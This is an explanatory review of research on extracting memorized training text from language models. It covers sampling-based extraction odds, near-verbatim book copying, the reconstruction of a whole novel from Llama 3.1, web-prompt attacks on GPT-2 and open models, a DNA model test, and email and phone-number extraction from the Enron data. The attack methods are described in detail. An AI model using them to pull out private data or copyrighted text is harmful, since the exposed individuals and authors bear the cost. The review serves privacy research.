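The standard test uses greedy decoding, which gives the same reply to a prompt every time, so it amounts to a single attempt. Many deployed models sample their replies, so a user can ask again and may get a different one. In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) therefore ask how many attempts an attacker would need.

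The analysis starts from p_z, the probability that one query produces the exact suffix. A researcher who has the suffix can compute p_z in one pass through the model, without generating any replies.

If each query is independent, the probability that n queries all fail is (1 − p_z)ⁿ. To succeed at least once with probability p, the attacker needs

1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ ≥ p, which means n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

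Suppose a query returns Marta Quillon's number with probability 0.01, and the attacker wants a 90% chance of seeing it at least once. The attacker then needs at least log(0.1) / log(0.99) ≈ 229.1 queries, which rounds up to 230. Those 230 replies would contain the right number 2.3 times on average. If the model gives some wrong number more often, choosing the most frequent answer won't work. Hayes and colleagues note that an attacker can often check phone and credit card numbers by other means, but checking the candidates here could take more than 200 phone calls.

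Greedy decoding can miss text that sampling would find. In an example with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, greedy decoding got the first 36 tokens of the suffix right but missed the next one, which was only the second most probable. Given that token, every later token in the suffix would have been the most probable. With sampling, the full suffix had a probability of 16.2%, so an attacker would need about six queries on average to extract it.

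On 10,000 Enron passages, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model had a greedy extraction rate of 1.3%. With unlimited sampling, the rate could reach at most 9.04%, because the sampling method allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step and the other suffixes contained at least one token outside that list. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the greedy rate was 3.07% and the maximum with sampling was 16.07%.

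Hayes and colleagues checked that these weren't lucky guesses by running the same test on emails from outside the corpus. The suffix had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 queries for 4.4% of the training passages, but only 0.3% of the unseen ones.

The greedy rate, which the standard test reports, can also overstate the risk when an attacker's queries are limited. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, sampling needs about 169 queries per passage to match the greedy rate if extraction must be 99.9% certain, and about 17 if a 50% chance is enough.

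Some memorized text would take more queries to extract than any attacker could make. In their work on memorization and realistic extraction, Cooper and colleagues found book passages with probabilities around 10⁻²¹ that were still more probable than comparable text from outside the corpus. An attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ queries for a 95% chance of seeing such a passage once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second.

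An attacker who controls the sampling settings can improve the odds. Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on those odds from the rank of each correct token, where rank 1 is the model's most probable choice. A token of rank r can't have a probability above 1/r, so the chance of producing the whole suffix in one query is at most the product of these fractions. If 48 of the 50 correct tokens have rank 1, one has rank 2 and one has rank 5, the limit is 1/2 × 1/5, or 1 in 10. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker couldn't choose the best settings for each token, because that requires knowing the correct token's rank.

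### Counting copies with small differences

Exact matching misses copies with trivial differences. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) also counts an output if at most five token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the true suffix.

The risk is then the combined probability of all such outputs, but there are far too many to add up. For a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix already gives more than a trillion versions. Estimating the probability by sampling can take about 100,000 replies per passage.

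Instead, the researchers used beam search, which extends several partial replies at once and keeps only the most probable ones at each step. They kept 20 at each step, then added up the probabilities of the finished replies that were close enough to the true suffix. This can miss some near-copies, so the total is a minimum. The search takes about as much computation as sampling 20 replies.

Researchers tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training corpus, using 50-token prefixes and suffixes. For sampling, they counted a passage as extracted if a single query had at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of success.

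| Method | Exact copies | Copies with up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Sampling | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing for both sampling and small differences gives roughly four times the rate of the standard test. For Wikipedia passages written after the model was trained, the rates stayed close to zero.

The effect was larger for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 overlapping passages from the book met the threshold only when near-copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the model had no chance of producing the exact text under the sampling method. A typical difference was a space after a dash. The smallest Llama 2 model had only 76 such passages. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the model may have trained on several editions of the book. If so, it would also be unclear which edition an attacker should copy the prefix from.

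Near-verbatim extraction rates are more informative about copyright than about personal data. A misplaced space hardly matters in a novel, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless.

### Two hundred books

Average extraction rates hide large differences between individual works. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that Meta used to train its Llama models. They picked 100 of the books at random. The rest included popular and obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

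The researchers didn't know how the developers had split the books into training passages, so they tested 100-token passages starting every ten characters. An attacker who has a copy of a document but doesn't know how it was split could do the same. For each passage, the researchers computed the probability that the model would generate the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They then measured coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one 50-token continuation whose probability is above a chosen threshold.

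On average, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of passages from Books3, but it had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984*. The table compares the first Harry Potter book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% probability or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
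| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3. An attacker who had half of *Sandman Slim* would get almost nothing more from any of them, while for *Harry Potter* the outcome would depend on the model. Most of the 200 books resembled *Sandman Slim*. Coverage differed widely even among models of similar size. At the main threshold of 0.1%, coverage of *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B. The developers of Qwen and DeepSeek haven't disclosed whether they used Books3.

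Longer prefixes increased extraction much more for some books than for others. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage from Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For other books, almost nothing could be extracted even with 800 tokens. The method also found nothing in the main text of books published after the model's training, apart from popular quotations and standard copyright notices.

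Cooper and colleagues point out that copying a whole book with 50-token prefixes is unrealistic, because the attacker would already need at least half the book to prompt for the rest. At the lowest probability they counted, each suffix could also take 1,000 attempts, and the attacker would not know which reply was correct.

For one book, they found a way around this. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D", from the first line of *Harry Potter*, and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time. They added each new piece of text to the next prompt, so after the opening words the model was continuing its own output. Their program removed the model's end-of-text signals and inserted the chapter headings. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The attacker needed only a few words that anyone could find online, but this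 method can't recover most of the other books the researchers tested.

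## What can an attacker extract with general web text alone?

An attacker who has no part of the target document can still extract a lot of training text by prompting a model with snippets of ordinary web pages. Much of the extracted text appears many times in the corpus, such as licences, code and news. The attacker can't choose which passages the model outputs, so this method is poorly suited to finding a particular person's phone number.

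### The attack on GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and never released that text. Carlini and colleagues chose the model for their 2020 attack partly because, without the text, they couldn't accidentally use knowledge of it. The pages were public, so the attack would reveal few real secrets.

The researchers first gave the largest GPT-2 model nothing but the token that marks the start of a text. They generated 200,000 samples of 256 tokens, drawing each token from the 40 most probable, and ranked the samples by perplexity:

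perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is low when the model gives high probability to each token, as it should for memorized text. The best-ranked samples included the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site. Several hundred of the 200,000 samples were copies of those guidelines. The ranking also produced many false alarms, mostly a single phrase repeated over and over. All the memorized text the researchers found this way had probably appeared in the corpus many times.

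A sample generated without a prompt has to be probable from beginning to end, so the same few texts keep recurring. To get more variety, the researchers made two more sets of 200,000 samples each. For the first, they flattened the model's probabilities at the start of each sample and restored them over the first 20 tokens. For the second, they began each sample with 5 to 10 tokens from 50 megabytes of Common Crawl text, after removing HTML and repeated lines.

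Carlini et al. took their prompts from Common Crawl because OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training pages differently, which made the prompts less likely to come from that corpus. They acknowledge in a footnote that the two datasets may overlap, which would let the attack "cheat", but they doubt this affected the results much because shared pages should be rare and each prompt was only 5 to 10 tokens long.

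The researchers next ranked the samples to find those most likely to contain memorized text, using perplexity and five other measures. Two compared the model's perplexity with that of a smaller GPT-2 model, which should have memorized less. A third compared it with how well zlib, a compression program, could shrink the text. Common phrases and repetitive text are also easy for a small model to predict or for zlib to compress, so these comparisons rank such text lower. A fourth compared the model's perplexity on each sample with its perplexity on a lowercase copy, and the last used the lowest perplexity in any 50-token window.

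For each combination of sample set and ranking, the researchers selected 100 samples from the top 1,000, skipping near-duplicates. One of four authors searched Google for each sample and counted it as memorized if a non-trivial part matched a web page exactly. OpenAI checked all 1,800 samples against the real corpus. The table gives the number memorized out of each 100.

| Ranking | No prompt | No prompt, varied openings | Common Crawl prompt |
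|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lowercase copy | 53 | 22 | 60 |
| Distinct examples in total | 191 | 140 | 273 |

The three sets yielded 604 memorized examples. The Common Crawl prompts produced the most, about 1.4 times as many as sampling without a prompt. The ranking method made a larger difference. Among the unprompted samples, ranking by the zlib comparison instead of perplexity raised the count from 9 to 59. The researchers inspected only 0.3% of their 600,000 samples, so the true number was probably much higher.

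News stories were the largest category, with 109 examples, followed by 79 log files and error reports. Only 32 examples contained contact details, half of them for businesses and half for private individuals. Some of the memorized text had since disappeared from the pages it came from.

Several examples each came from a single document, including the usernames of six people in a chat log. But one document can contain the same string many times. The researchers list nine random-looking strings that each appeared between 10 and 311 times on a single page.

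They studied this effect with a page that listed Reddit links, some of them repeatedly. They prompted the model with the links' shared opening and generated 10,000 continuations. The largest model produced every tested link that occurred at least 33 times, and none that occurred 17 times or fewer. Fifty copies of Marta Quillon's signature would be above that range, but the attacker would need an equally specific opening as a prompt.

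Short web prompts are also unreliable. When the researchers reused the same prompts, they couldn't reliably extract any of the 273 examples from the Common Crawl set. They could reliably extract nearly all of them by prompting with all the text that preceded each passage in its source. The short prompts had succeeded because there were 200,000 of them, and an attacker couldn't have known in advance which prompt would produce which passage.

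*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) tested a different ranking on 14,000 new GPT-2 samples, generated from Common Crawl prompts of the same length. This ranking uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, so the attacker needs access to the model's internals. Its scores had a correlation of 0.48 with how similar each sample was to the text that followed the prompt on the crawled page, compared with 0.32 for the best of the older rankings.

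This is weaker evidence of memorization than the 2020 study provides. Zaree and colleagues compared the output with the crawled pages rather than with GPT-2's corpus, so they would have missed text memorized from other pages. They might also have counted predictable text as memorized. One of their two examples is an alphabetical list of countries, which a model could continue without having seen that page. They calculated the correlations on only the 1,000 most similar and 1,000 least similar samples, which tends to make correlations look stronger.

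### A billion tokens from each open model

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 attack on nine models with public training corpora, which let them check the output automatically. They downloaded 100 megabytes of Wikipedia, drew random five-token prompts from it, and generated a billion tokens with each model. They used each model's training corpus only afterward, when they searched it for every stretch of at least 50 tokens from the output.

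| Model | Parameters (billions) | Share of output memorized | Distinct 50-token strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 3 | 0.772% | 1,596,928 |
| RedPajama | 7 | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 | 0.160% | 365,479 |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 | 0.220% | 591,475 |
| Pythia | 1.4 | 0.453% | 811,384 |
| Pythia, deduplicated | 1.4 | 0.578% | 837,582 |
| Pythia | 6.9 | 0.548% | 1,281,172 |
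| Pythia, deduplicated | 6.9 | 0.596% | 1,313,758 |

Larger models generally produced more memorized text. The Pythia models trained on deduplicated data produced slightly more than the ordinary ones, which Nasr and colleagues attribute to deduplication that was too coarse.

The number of strings overstates the number of passages because the strings overlap. A copied passage of 256 tokens contains 207 strings of 50 tokens, each starting one token later than the one before. For the largest GPT-Neo model, copied text makes up 0.22% of a billion tokens, or 2.2 million, but 591,475 strings without overlap would take up almost 30 million. Nasr and colleagues contrast their string counts with the roughly 600 sequences from GPT-2, but the GPT-2 figure counts whole samples. If GPT-2 had copied all 604 samples from end to end, they would contain about 125,000 strings.

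The attack kept finding new text as the researchers generated more. With 500 times as much output, the largest GPT-Neo model yielded over 30 million distinct strings. Comparing models on a short run can be misleading. The smallest Pythia model at first yielded more distinct text than the largest GPT-Neo model, but it began to repeat itself sooner and fell behind.

Nasr and colleagues also tried to predict how much text a longer attack would find, using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Ecologists mark N fish, later catch K, and count the L that have marks, which gives an estimate of NK/L. This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some memorized strings far more often than others, so the method badly underestimates the number of memorized strings.

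Nasr and colleagues got better results with Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of strings seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one is new. If an attacker has collected N memorized strings, counting repeats, and N₁ of them have appeared exactly once, that chance is roughly N₁/N. If N is 1,000 and N₁ is 400, it is about 40%. They used a smoothed version and updated it through simulated future draws. From the first billion tokens, this method predicted 3.6 million distinct strings for the largest GPT-Neo model, about a tenth of what the longer run found.

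### Poor prompts or poor checking?

Earlier attacks had recovered far less training text than tests with true prefixes, either because outsiders' prompts were worse or because nobody could verify most of the output. The attack on GPT-2 had confirmed only about 0.00001% of the corpus. Nasr and colleagues concluded that verification was the main problem. Their prompts were no more sophisticated than those of 2020, but they could check all of the output. The best evidence comes from their own test of GPT-2, in which they generated a billion tokens and compared them with nine terabytes of public text as a substitute for the unreleased corpus. They found 165,628 distinct memorized strings. They had more than six times as much output as the 2020 study, but they no longer had to search for each sample by hand.

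They also compared the two kinds of memorization directly. They took passages from the Pile that earlier researchers had tested on the largest GPT-Neo model with true prefixes, and checked which ones had also appeared in the model's output from random Wikipedia prompts.

| | Recovered with the true prefix | Not recovered with the true prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Found with Wikipedia prompts | 1,799 | 618 |
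| Not found with Wikipedia prompts | 3,211 | 11,019 |

The true prefix recovered 30.1% of the passages, and the Wikipedia prompts recovered 14.5%. These rates are much higher than for the corpus as a whole, probably because the earlier study overrepresented repeated text. The Wikipedia prompts also recovered about 36% of the passages that the true prefix recovered. If true prefixes were orders of magnitude better at extracting memorized text, this overlap should have been tiny.

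The Wikipedia prompts recovered 618 passages that the standard laboratory test missed, so that test isn't a strict upper limit on extraction either. Nasr and colleagues suspect that greedy decoding caused the misses.

For an attacker who wants a particular passage, prompting with its true prefix is much more efficient than prompting with general web text. The attack with Wikipedia prompts generated several hundred billion tokens and still missed almost two thirds of the passages that could each be recovered by a single query with the true prefix.

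### Can a prompt be free of training text?

The attacker in these experiments knows some of the training data. The Pile and RedPajama both include Wikipedia, so the Wikipedia text that Nasr and colleagues used as prompts came from the models' own training data. This is realistic in one sense, since anyone can download Wikipedia and guess that a model trained on it. But it means their results don't come from prompts outside the training data.

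Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, made a greater effort to keep training text out of their prompts. They tested three models whose training corpora are fully public: Comma, trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, a version of Comma trained further on Danish and English; and the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. For prompts, they took everyday sentences from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers, and discarded any that occurred in the tested model's corpus. This removed 826 of 2,000 sentences for Olmo 3.

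The remaining prompts still contained shorter phrases from the corpora, with the longest match in each prompt averaging 6.5 to 8 tokens. Almost any five-word phrase is likely to occur in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The overlap that worried the GPT-2 researchers is therefore hard to avoid, but a common phrase of that length gives the attacker little information about any particular document.

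The researchers compared these sentences with four alternatives: no prompt, one common word, sentences from sources similar to the training data but outside it, and the first 50 tokens of real training documents. For each, they generated about 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens and searched the whole corpus for matches. The table gives the share of continuations that contain at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range across models and corpora.

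| Prompt | Continuations with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentence from a similar source | 1.4–2.8% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Prompts from sources similar to the corpus's worked better than everyday sentences, so knowing the general kind of text in the corpus helps. Real training text was about 4 to 28 times as productive per query as either kind of sentence, which suggests that good prompts matter more than the GPT-Neo results imply.

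But when prompted with real prefixes, the model reproduced the same document's next 50 tokens in only 1.0% to 2.2% of continuations. Most of the long matches came from other documents, so a test that checks only for the true suffix would have missed them.

Giving the model no prompt often worked at least as well as giving it real training text. Olmo 3 had the highest rate, 41.4%, and most of its longest matches were coding exercises and other code. About half of Comma's were licences and code. When Barmina and colleagues counted only strings that occur once in the corpus, Comma still produced a long match in 6.6% of unprompted continuations, compared with 5.1% with real prefixes.

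This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 study, in which web prompts beat no prompt, because the two studies counted different things. The GPT-2 study removed near-duplicates and counted distinct examples, so hundreds of copies of the Vaughn Live guidelines added very little to its total. Barmina and colleagues counted every continuation with a long match, including repeated ones. An attacker who wants many different passages may still benefit from varied web prompts, even if those prompts produce copied text less often.

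Attackers can also use prompts that aren't natural text. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) searched for prompts that make a model very uncertain about what comes next, which they had seen happen just before models produced memorized text. The method requires access to the model's inner workings but no training data. Its extraction rate reached up to 22.2% on Llama 2 70B. Ko and colleagues designed it to extract any training text it can, so it doesn't help an attacker find a chosen document.

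### A test on DNA

In October 2026, Mao and colleagues applied the same general approach to the DNA model Evo 2. They prompted it with short stretches of DNA from plasmids (small DNA molecules separate from the chromosome) and phages (viruses that infect bacteria). The attacker sees the generated sequences but no probabilities.

Each of the 304 runs used 300 prompts, each 300 or 500 bases long. For each prompt, the researchers generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 bases, each with a different random seed. They reasoned that if many continuations of one prompt were nearly identical, the model might be reproducing a memorized sequence, so they looked for clusters of at least eight continuations in which every pair was at least 99% identical over at least 70% of its length.

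They found 888 such clusters and compared them with training data they hadn't used for prompts. In 85 clusters, or 9.6%, at least one continuation matched a training segment of 500 bases or more with at least 99% identity. The longest matches covered all 5,000 bases.

An attacker may learn nothing from a match of this kind, because DNA contains many repetitive stretches and related organisms share long, nearly identical sequences. The attacker's own collection may already contain a close relative of the sequence that the model produced. Mao and colleagues therefore removed repetitive results and those that matched more than one training record, then screened out sequences with close relatives among the attacker's phages or plasmids.

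| Requirement | Clusters remaining |
|---|---|
| At least eight nearly identical continuations | 888 |
| Match of at least 500 bases in the training data | 85 |
| Only one matching record, and not repetitive | 22 |
| No relative in the attacker's collection at 99% identity | 11 |
| No relative in the attacker's collection at 98% identity | 4 |

The last four clusters came from only two stretches of DNA, one in a phage and one in a plasmid. The target for the runs was about 2.7 million continuations. Each continuation takes 100 to 110 seconds on an Nvidia A100, an AI chip, so a single chip would need about nine years to generate them all.

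Perplexity ranking did even worse here than on GPT-2. In a separate test, the researchers selected the lowest-perplexity continuation from each of 27 runs. None matched a training segment of 500 bases, and 26 were too repetitive to pass the filters.

All the prompts came from the training corpus. They were also much more specific than five tokens of Wikipedia, because a random stretch of 300 bases rarely occurs in unrelated organisms. This attacker is therefore more like someone who holds other records from the same corpus than someone who has only general text. An outsider could get the same sequences from public databases, but the results don't show how well prompts from outside the corpus would work.

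The experiment also lacks the comparison with unseen data that Cooper and colleagues require for a claim of memorization. A model that has learned the patterns common to a family of phages might produce long, nearly correct sequences from a member it has never seen. Screening against the attacker's own collection removes results the attacker could have copied from it, but can't distinguish memorization from this kind of prediction.

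## Does knowing some records help an attacker extract a particular person's details?

Having other people's records from the same corpus helps an attacker extract a chosen person's email address. In the most direct comparison, it raised the extraction rate for a single query from 3 or 4% to more than 8%, about half the rate when the attacker has the exact text that precedes the address in the corpus. Phone numbers are much harder to extract. It is less clear how much of the email extraction is memorization, because a model can often infer an address from a person's name and employer.

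### The same targets, with different prior knowledge

*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) compared several attacks on GPT-J-6B, whose training corpus, the Pile, includes the Enron emails. It used an existing list of 3,333 people outside Enron whose names and addresses appear in those emails. The list had only 404 email domains, and the 30 most common covered almost 45% of the people. An attacker who knew one person's address at a firm would therefore often know a target's domain, and the part before the @ usually follows one of a few patterns.

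To prevent this, the researchers kept one person per domain and dropped 32 whose names were too short or unclear. They gave the attacker the records of 64 of the remaining people and used the other 308 as targets. If Marta Quillon were a target, the attacker would know the addresses of 64 people from the same collection of emails, but not the address of anyone else at Larkmoor.

An attacker who knows only a person's name prompts the model with a fixed wording, such as "The email address of Marta Quillon is". Of the four wordings tested, the one that worked best imitated the header of a quoted email, with the line "Original Message" followed by the sender's name. Such headers are common in the Enron emails, so an attacker who chose this wording would already know something about the corpus.

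An attacker who also has other people's names and addresses can list some of them before the question, in the same format. With access to the model's internals, the attacker can instead use the 64 pairs to train a soft prompt, which is a string of numerical vectors. An attacker who has the text around other people's addresses can start the prompt with up to 100 tokens that preceded one of those addresses. This text comes from the same emails but doesn't concern the target. The strongest attacker has the exact text that preceded the target's own address.

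| Prior knowledge | Best single query | Any of many queries | Queries per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 2.6% | 14.0% | 256 |
| Name, and other people's names and addresses | 8.1% | 23.4% | 440 |
| The same, used to train a soft prompt | 8.1% | 21.7% | 164 |
| Name, and text before other people's addresses | 8.8% | 26.0% | 256 |
| The same, with more prompt lengths | 8.8% | 28.9% | 768 |
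| Exact text before the target's address | 15.6% | 39.0% | 256 |

The single-query rates for the name and the exact text come from sampled replies, while the other attacks used greedy decoding. Nakka and colleagues got different rates in a separate single-query test, 3.9% with the name and 21.5% with the exact text, probably because that test also used greedy decoding. Compared with those figures, the rate with other people's records is roughly double the rate with the name, and less than half the rate with the exact text.

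Other people's records hardly help an attacker who already has the exact text. A soft prompt trained on those records and added to the exact text reached 22.7% with a single query.

The researchers also picked the best single query after seeing how every version they tried did on the targets. An attacker could try prompts on the 64 known people first, but might still choose badly. The rate varied by as much as 8 percentage points depending on whose text the attacker put before the question, and some choices did worse than the name alone. The choice of example addresses mattered more than their number. Two well-chosen examples gave a rate of 7.8%, about the same as 32 examples.

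The many-query rates are even harder to compare because the attacks used different numbers of queries. An attack also counts as successful if the right address appears in any of the replies. With the name alone, 256 queries recovered the addresses of 43 of the 308 people, but each correct address was one of up to 256 candidates, which the attacker would still have to rank or test by hand.

An attacker can test email addresses by hand by writing to them. Nakka and colleagues simulated an attacker who recognises each success and adds it to the records used to train the soft prompt. After one round, the average extraction rate was between 4.0% and 7.3%, depending on the wording. After ten rounds, it was between 8.3% and 10.5%, with little improvement after the fifth.

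The pattern was similar on Pythia 6.9B, another model trained on the Pile. With many queries, attackers recovered 10.1% of addresses using the name alone, 23.4% using other people's addresses, 28.5% using the text before those addresses, and 35.7% using the text before the target's own address.

### Why other people's records help

The records seem to help mainly by steering the model towards the right part of its training data. Nakka and colleagues replaced the names in the example pairs with invented ones but kept the real email domains, and the examples worked almost as well as before. They worked noticeably less well when the domains were invented too. The researchers also had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write emails between employees of an energy company like Enron. Putting these emails before the question helped much less than putting real ones there.

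Even a very short piece of real text can help an attacker. Adding five tokens of punctuation and line breaks from the end of an email header raised the single-query extraction rate for the best wording from 3.9% to 6.8%. A similar fragment with slightly different punctuation gave 5.5%. An attacker could find such fragments by trial and error, but it would be easier with real messages to copy from.

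Soft prompts, by contrast, did worse than the plain question when the researchers trained them on pairs with invented names, even with the real domains. Training may need real links between names and addresses, while examples in an ordinary prompt may only need to look like the corpus.

Records from the wrong corpus can make an attack less effective. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on medical conversations containing invented personal details. They then began each question with eight names and addresses from the Enron emails. With their own method of generating candidates, the share of targets whose address was among the top 50 fell from 15.9% to 8.0%, but with ordinary sampling it rose from 4.0% to 10.4%. Examples of public figures and their cities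 lowered the rate for cities under all three methods they tried.

This limits what an attacker gains from Common Crawl. Names and email addresses are easy to collect from the web, but they are most useful if the attacker knows which part of the corpus mentions the target and has real text from it.

### Phone numbers

Phone numbers are unrelated to their owners' names, so a model can't infer them the way it can infer an address. Nakka and colleagues ran the same attacks on the phone numbers of 436 people in the Enron emails.

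| Prior knowledge | GPT-J, one query | GPT-J, many queries | Pythia, one query | Pythia, many queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's name | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Name, and other people's numbers | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| Name, and text before other people's numbers | 1.6% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 15.6% |
| Exact text before the target's number | 4.1% | 11.7% | 4.4% | 12.4% |

An attack that used only each person's name recovered two of the 436 numbers from GPT-J with 256 queries per person. Someone who knew only Marta Quillon's name would therefore have almost no chance of getting her number this way. When the attack used text from other people's messages, it recovered about 36 numbers.

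On Pythia, other people's text worked better than the target's own preceding text when the attacker could make many queries. The difference in query budgets may explain this, since the attacker had 768 queries with other people's text and 256 with the target's. The researchers also picked the people for this test at random instead of choosing only one per company, so some prompts may have contained most of the digits of a colleague's number.

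### More models and more training

An attacker who has the exact text preceding a personal detail can also extract more by querying several models. In a study by More and colleagues, software identified 2,000 distinct pieces of personal data in the Pile, and the researchers prompted models with the text just before each one. The best single model produced the right detail in 22.16% of cases. The rate rose to 30.97% when success by any of several model sizes counted, and to 33.07% when success by any of several checkpoints of one model counted.

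These gains required far fewer replies than the attacks with hundreds of queries, so the attacker would have fewer candidates to check. But the test counted an extraction as successful if the detail appeared anywhere in the first 100 tokens of a reply, which gives common details more chances to appear by accident.

Prior knowledge makes less difference when the model has memorized more. Nakka and colleagues trained GPT-J for two more passes over most of the Enron emails and repeated the attacks. With a single query, an attacker who had only the name recovered 20.8% of the addresses, compared with 27.9% for one who also had other people's addresses and 49.6% for one who had the exact text. With many queries, the rates were 58.1%, 60.4% and 73.1%. After the extra training, the attacker could therefore use the name alone to get most of what was recoverable with other people's addresses.

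### How much of the answer is in the prompt?

All these tests count a success when the model produces the right detail, regardless of how it did so. In January 2026, Luo and colleagues argued that many of these successes are guesses. If the prompt contains "Marta Quillon" and "Larkmoor Dental Supply", a model that has never seen her email address might still write marta.quillon@larkmoordental.example.

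To measure this, they calculate how much of the hidden detail is already in the prompt. Let s be the hidden detail and p the prompt, both in lower case and without spaces or punctuation, and let LCS(s, p) be the length of the longest unbroken string that occurs in both. The overlap score is

c(s, p) = LCS(s, p) / length(s).

The score runs from 0 to 1. For an email address, they drop the ending, such as ".com", score the parts before and after the @ separately, and average the two scores, weighted by length. For a phone number, they compare only the digits.

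| Text in the prompt | Hidden detail | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "The email of Marta Quillon is" | marta.quillon@larkmoordental.example | 0.54 |
| "The email of Marta Quillon is" | marta.quillon at Gmail | 0.94 |
| Signature with her name and employer | marta.quillon@larkmoordental.example | 1.00 |
| Fax number 555-0143 | 555-0142 | 0.86 |

In the first example, the prompt contains all 12 letters before the @ but at most two consecutive letters of the 14-letter domain, so the score is (12 + 2) / 26, or 0.54. The Gmail address scores higher because "email" already contains four of the five letters of "gmail".

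Luo and colleagues tested three mGPT models, with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, on the passages they had collected from mC4. The passages covered nearly 49,000 people in 32 languages. They prompted the models with the text before each email address or phone number and checked whether a single greedy reply of up to 15 tokens contained that address or number.

| Model size | Detail | Recovered | Rate | Average overlap, recovered | Average overlap, not recovered |
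|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion | Email | 527 | 1.08% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 13 billion | Phone | 118 | 0.23% | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| 1.3 billion | Email | 364 | 0.75% | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 1.3 billion | Phone | 91 | 0.19% | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| 560 million | Email | 111 | 0.23% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 560 million | Phone | 17 | 0.03% | 0.89 | 0.18 |

The rates were low, and nearly all the successes came from prompts that already contained most of the answer. Among prompts with a score below 0.5, the rate was almost zero in every language. Half of the phone numbers that the largest model recovered were French, and many of those were near-duplicates of another number in the prompt, such as a fax number or a neighbouring extension.

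The researchers also tried prompts with only the person's name, or the name and one other detail. The largest model recovered email addresses for 0.06% of these prompts, and more than 80% of the correct addresses were at Gmail. It recovered phone numbers only 12 times, each time from a prompt that included an email address containing the phone number's digits.

When Luo and colleagues used English prompts for every language instead of translating them, the number of Gmail addresses the largest model guessed correctly rose from 143 to 273, while the number at other providers rose only from 29 to 34. They suspect that the letters "mail" in the English prompts push the model towards "gmail". If the model were recalling particular addresses, the change in prompts would not be expected to favor one provider in this way.

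The best evidence that the model was guessing comes from 16,826 further examples whose email addresses were not in the training data. At the same level of overlap, the model got these addresses right about as often as those it had trained on, whether the prompt contained the preceding text or the name. If many of the successes came from memorization, the model should have done clearly better on the addresses in its training data.

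Finally, they asked the models for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone or giving any part of the answer. The largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers in about 328 million tokens of output. Many of the addresses were generic, beginning with "info" or "service". A model that writes enough well-formed phone numbers will produce some real ones by chance, and a number without a name doesn't help an attacker who is looking for Marta Quillon's number.

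### Does the argument hold for other attacks?

A correct guess at a firstname.lastname address isn't a leak of training data, and an attacker could make the same guess without a model. The comparison with unseen addresses supports guessing well as the explanation for the models and prompts Luo and colleagues tested.

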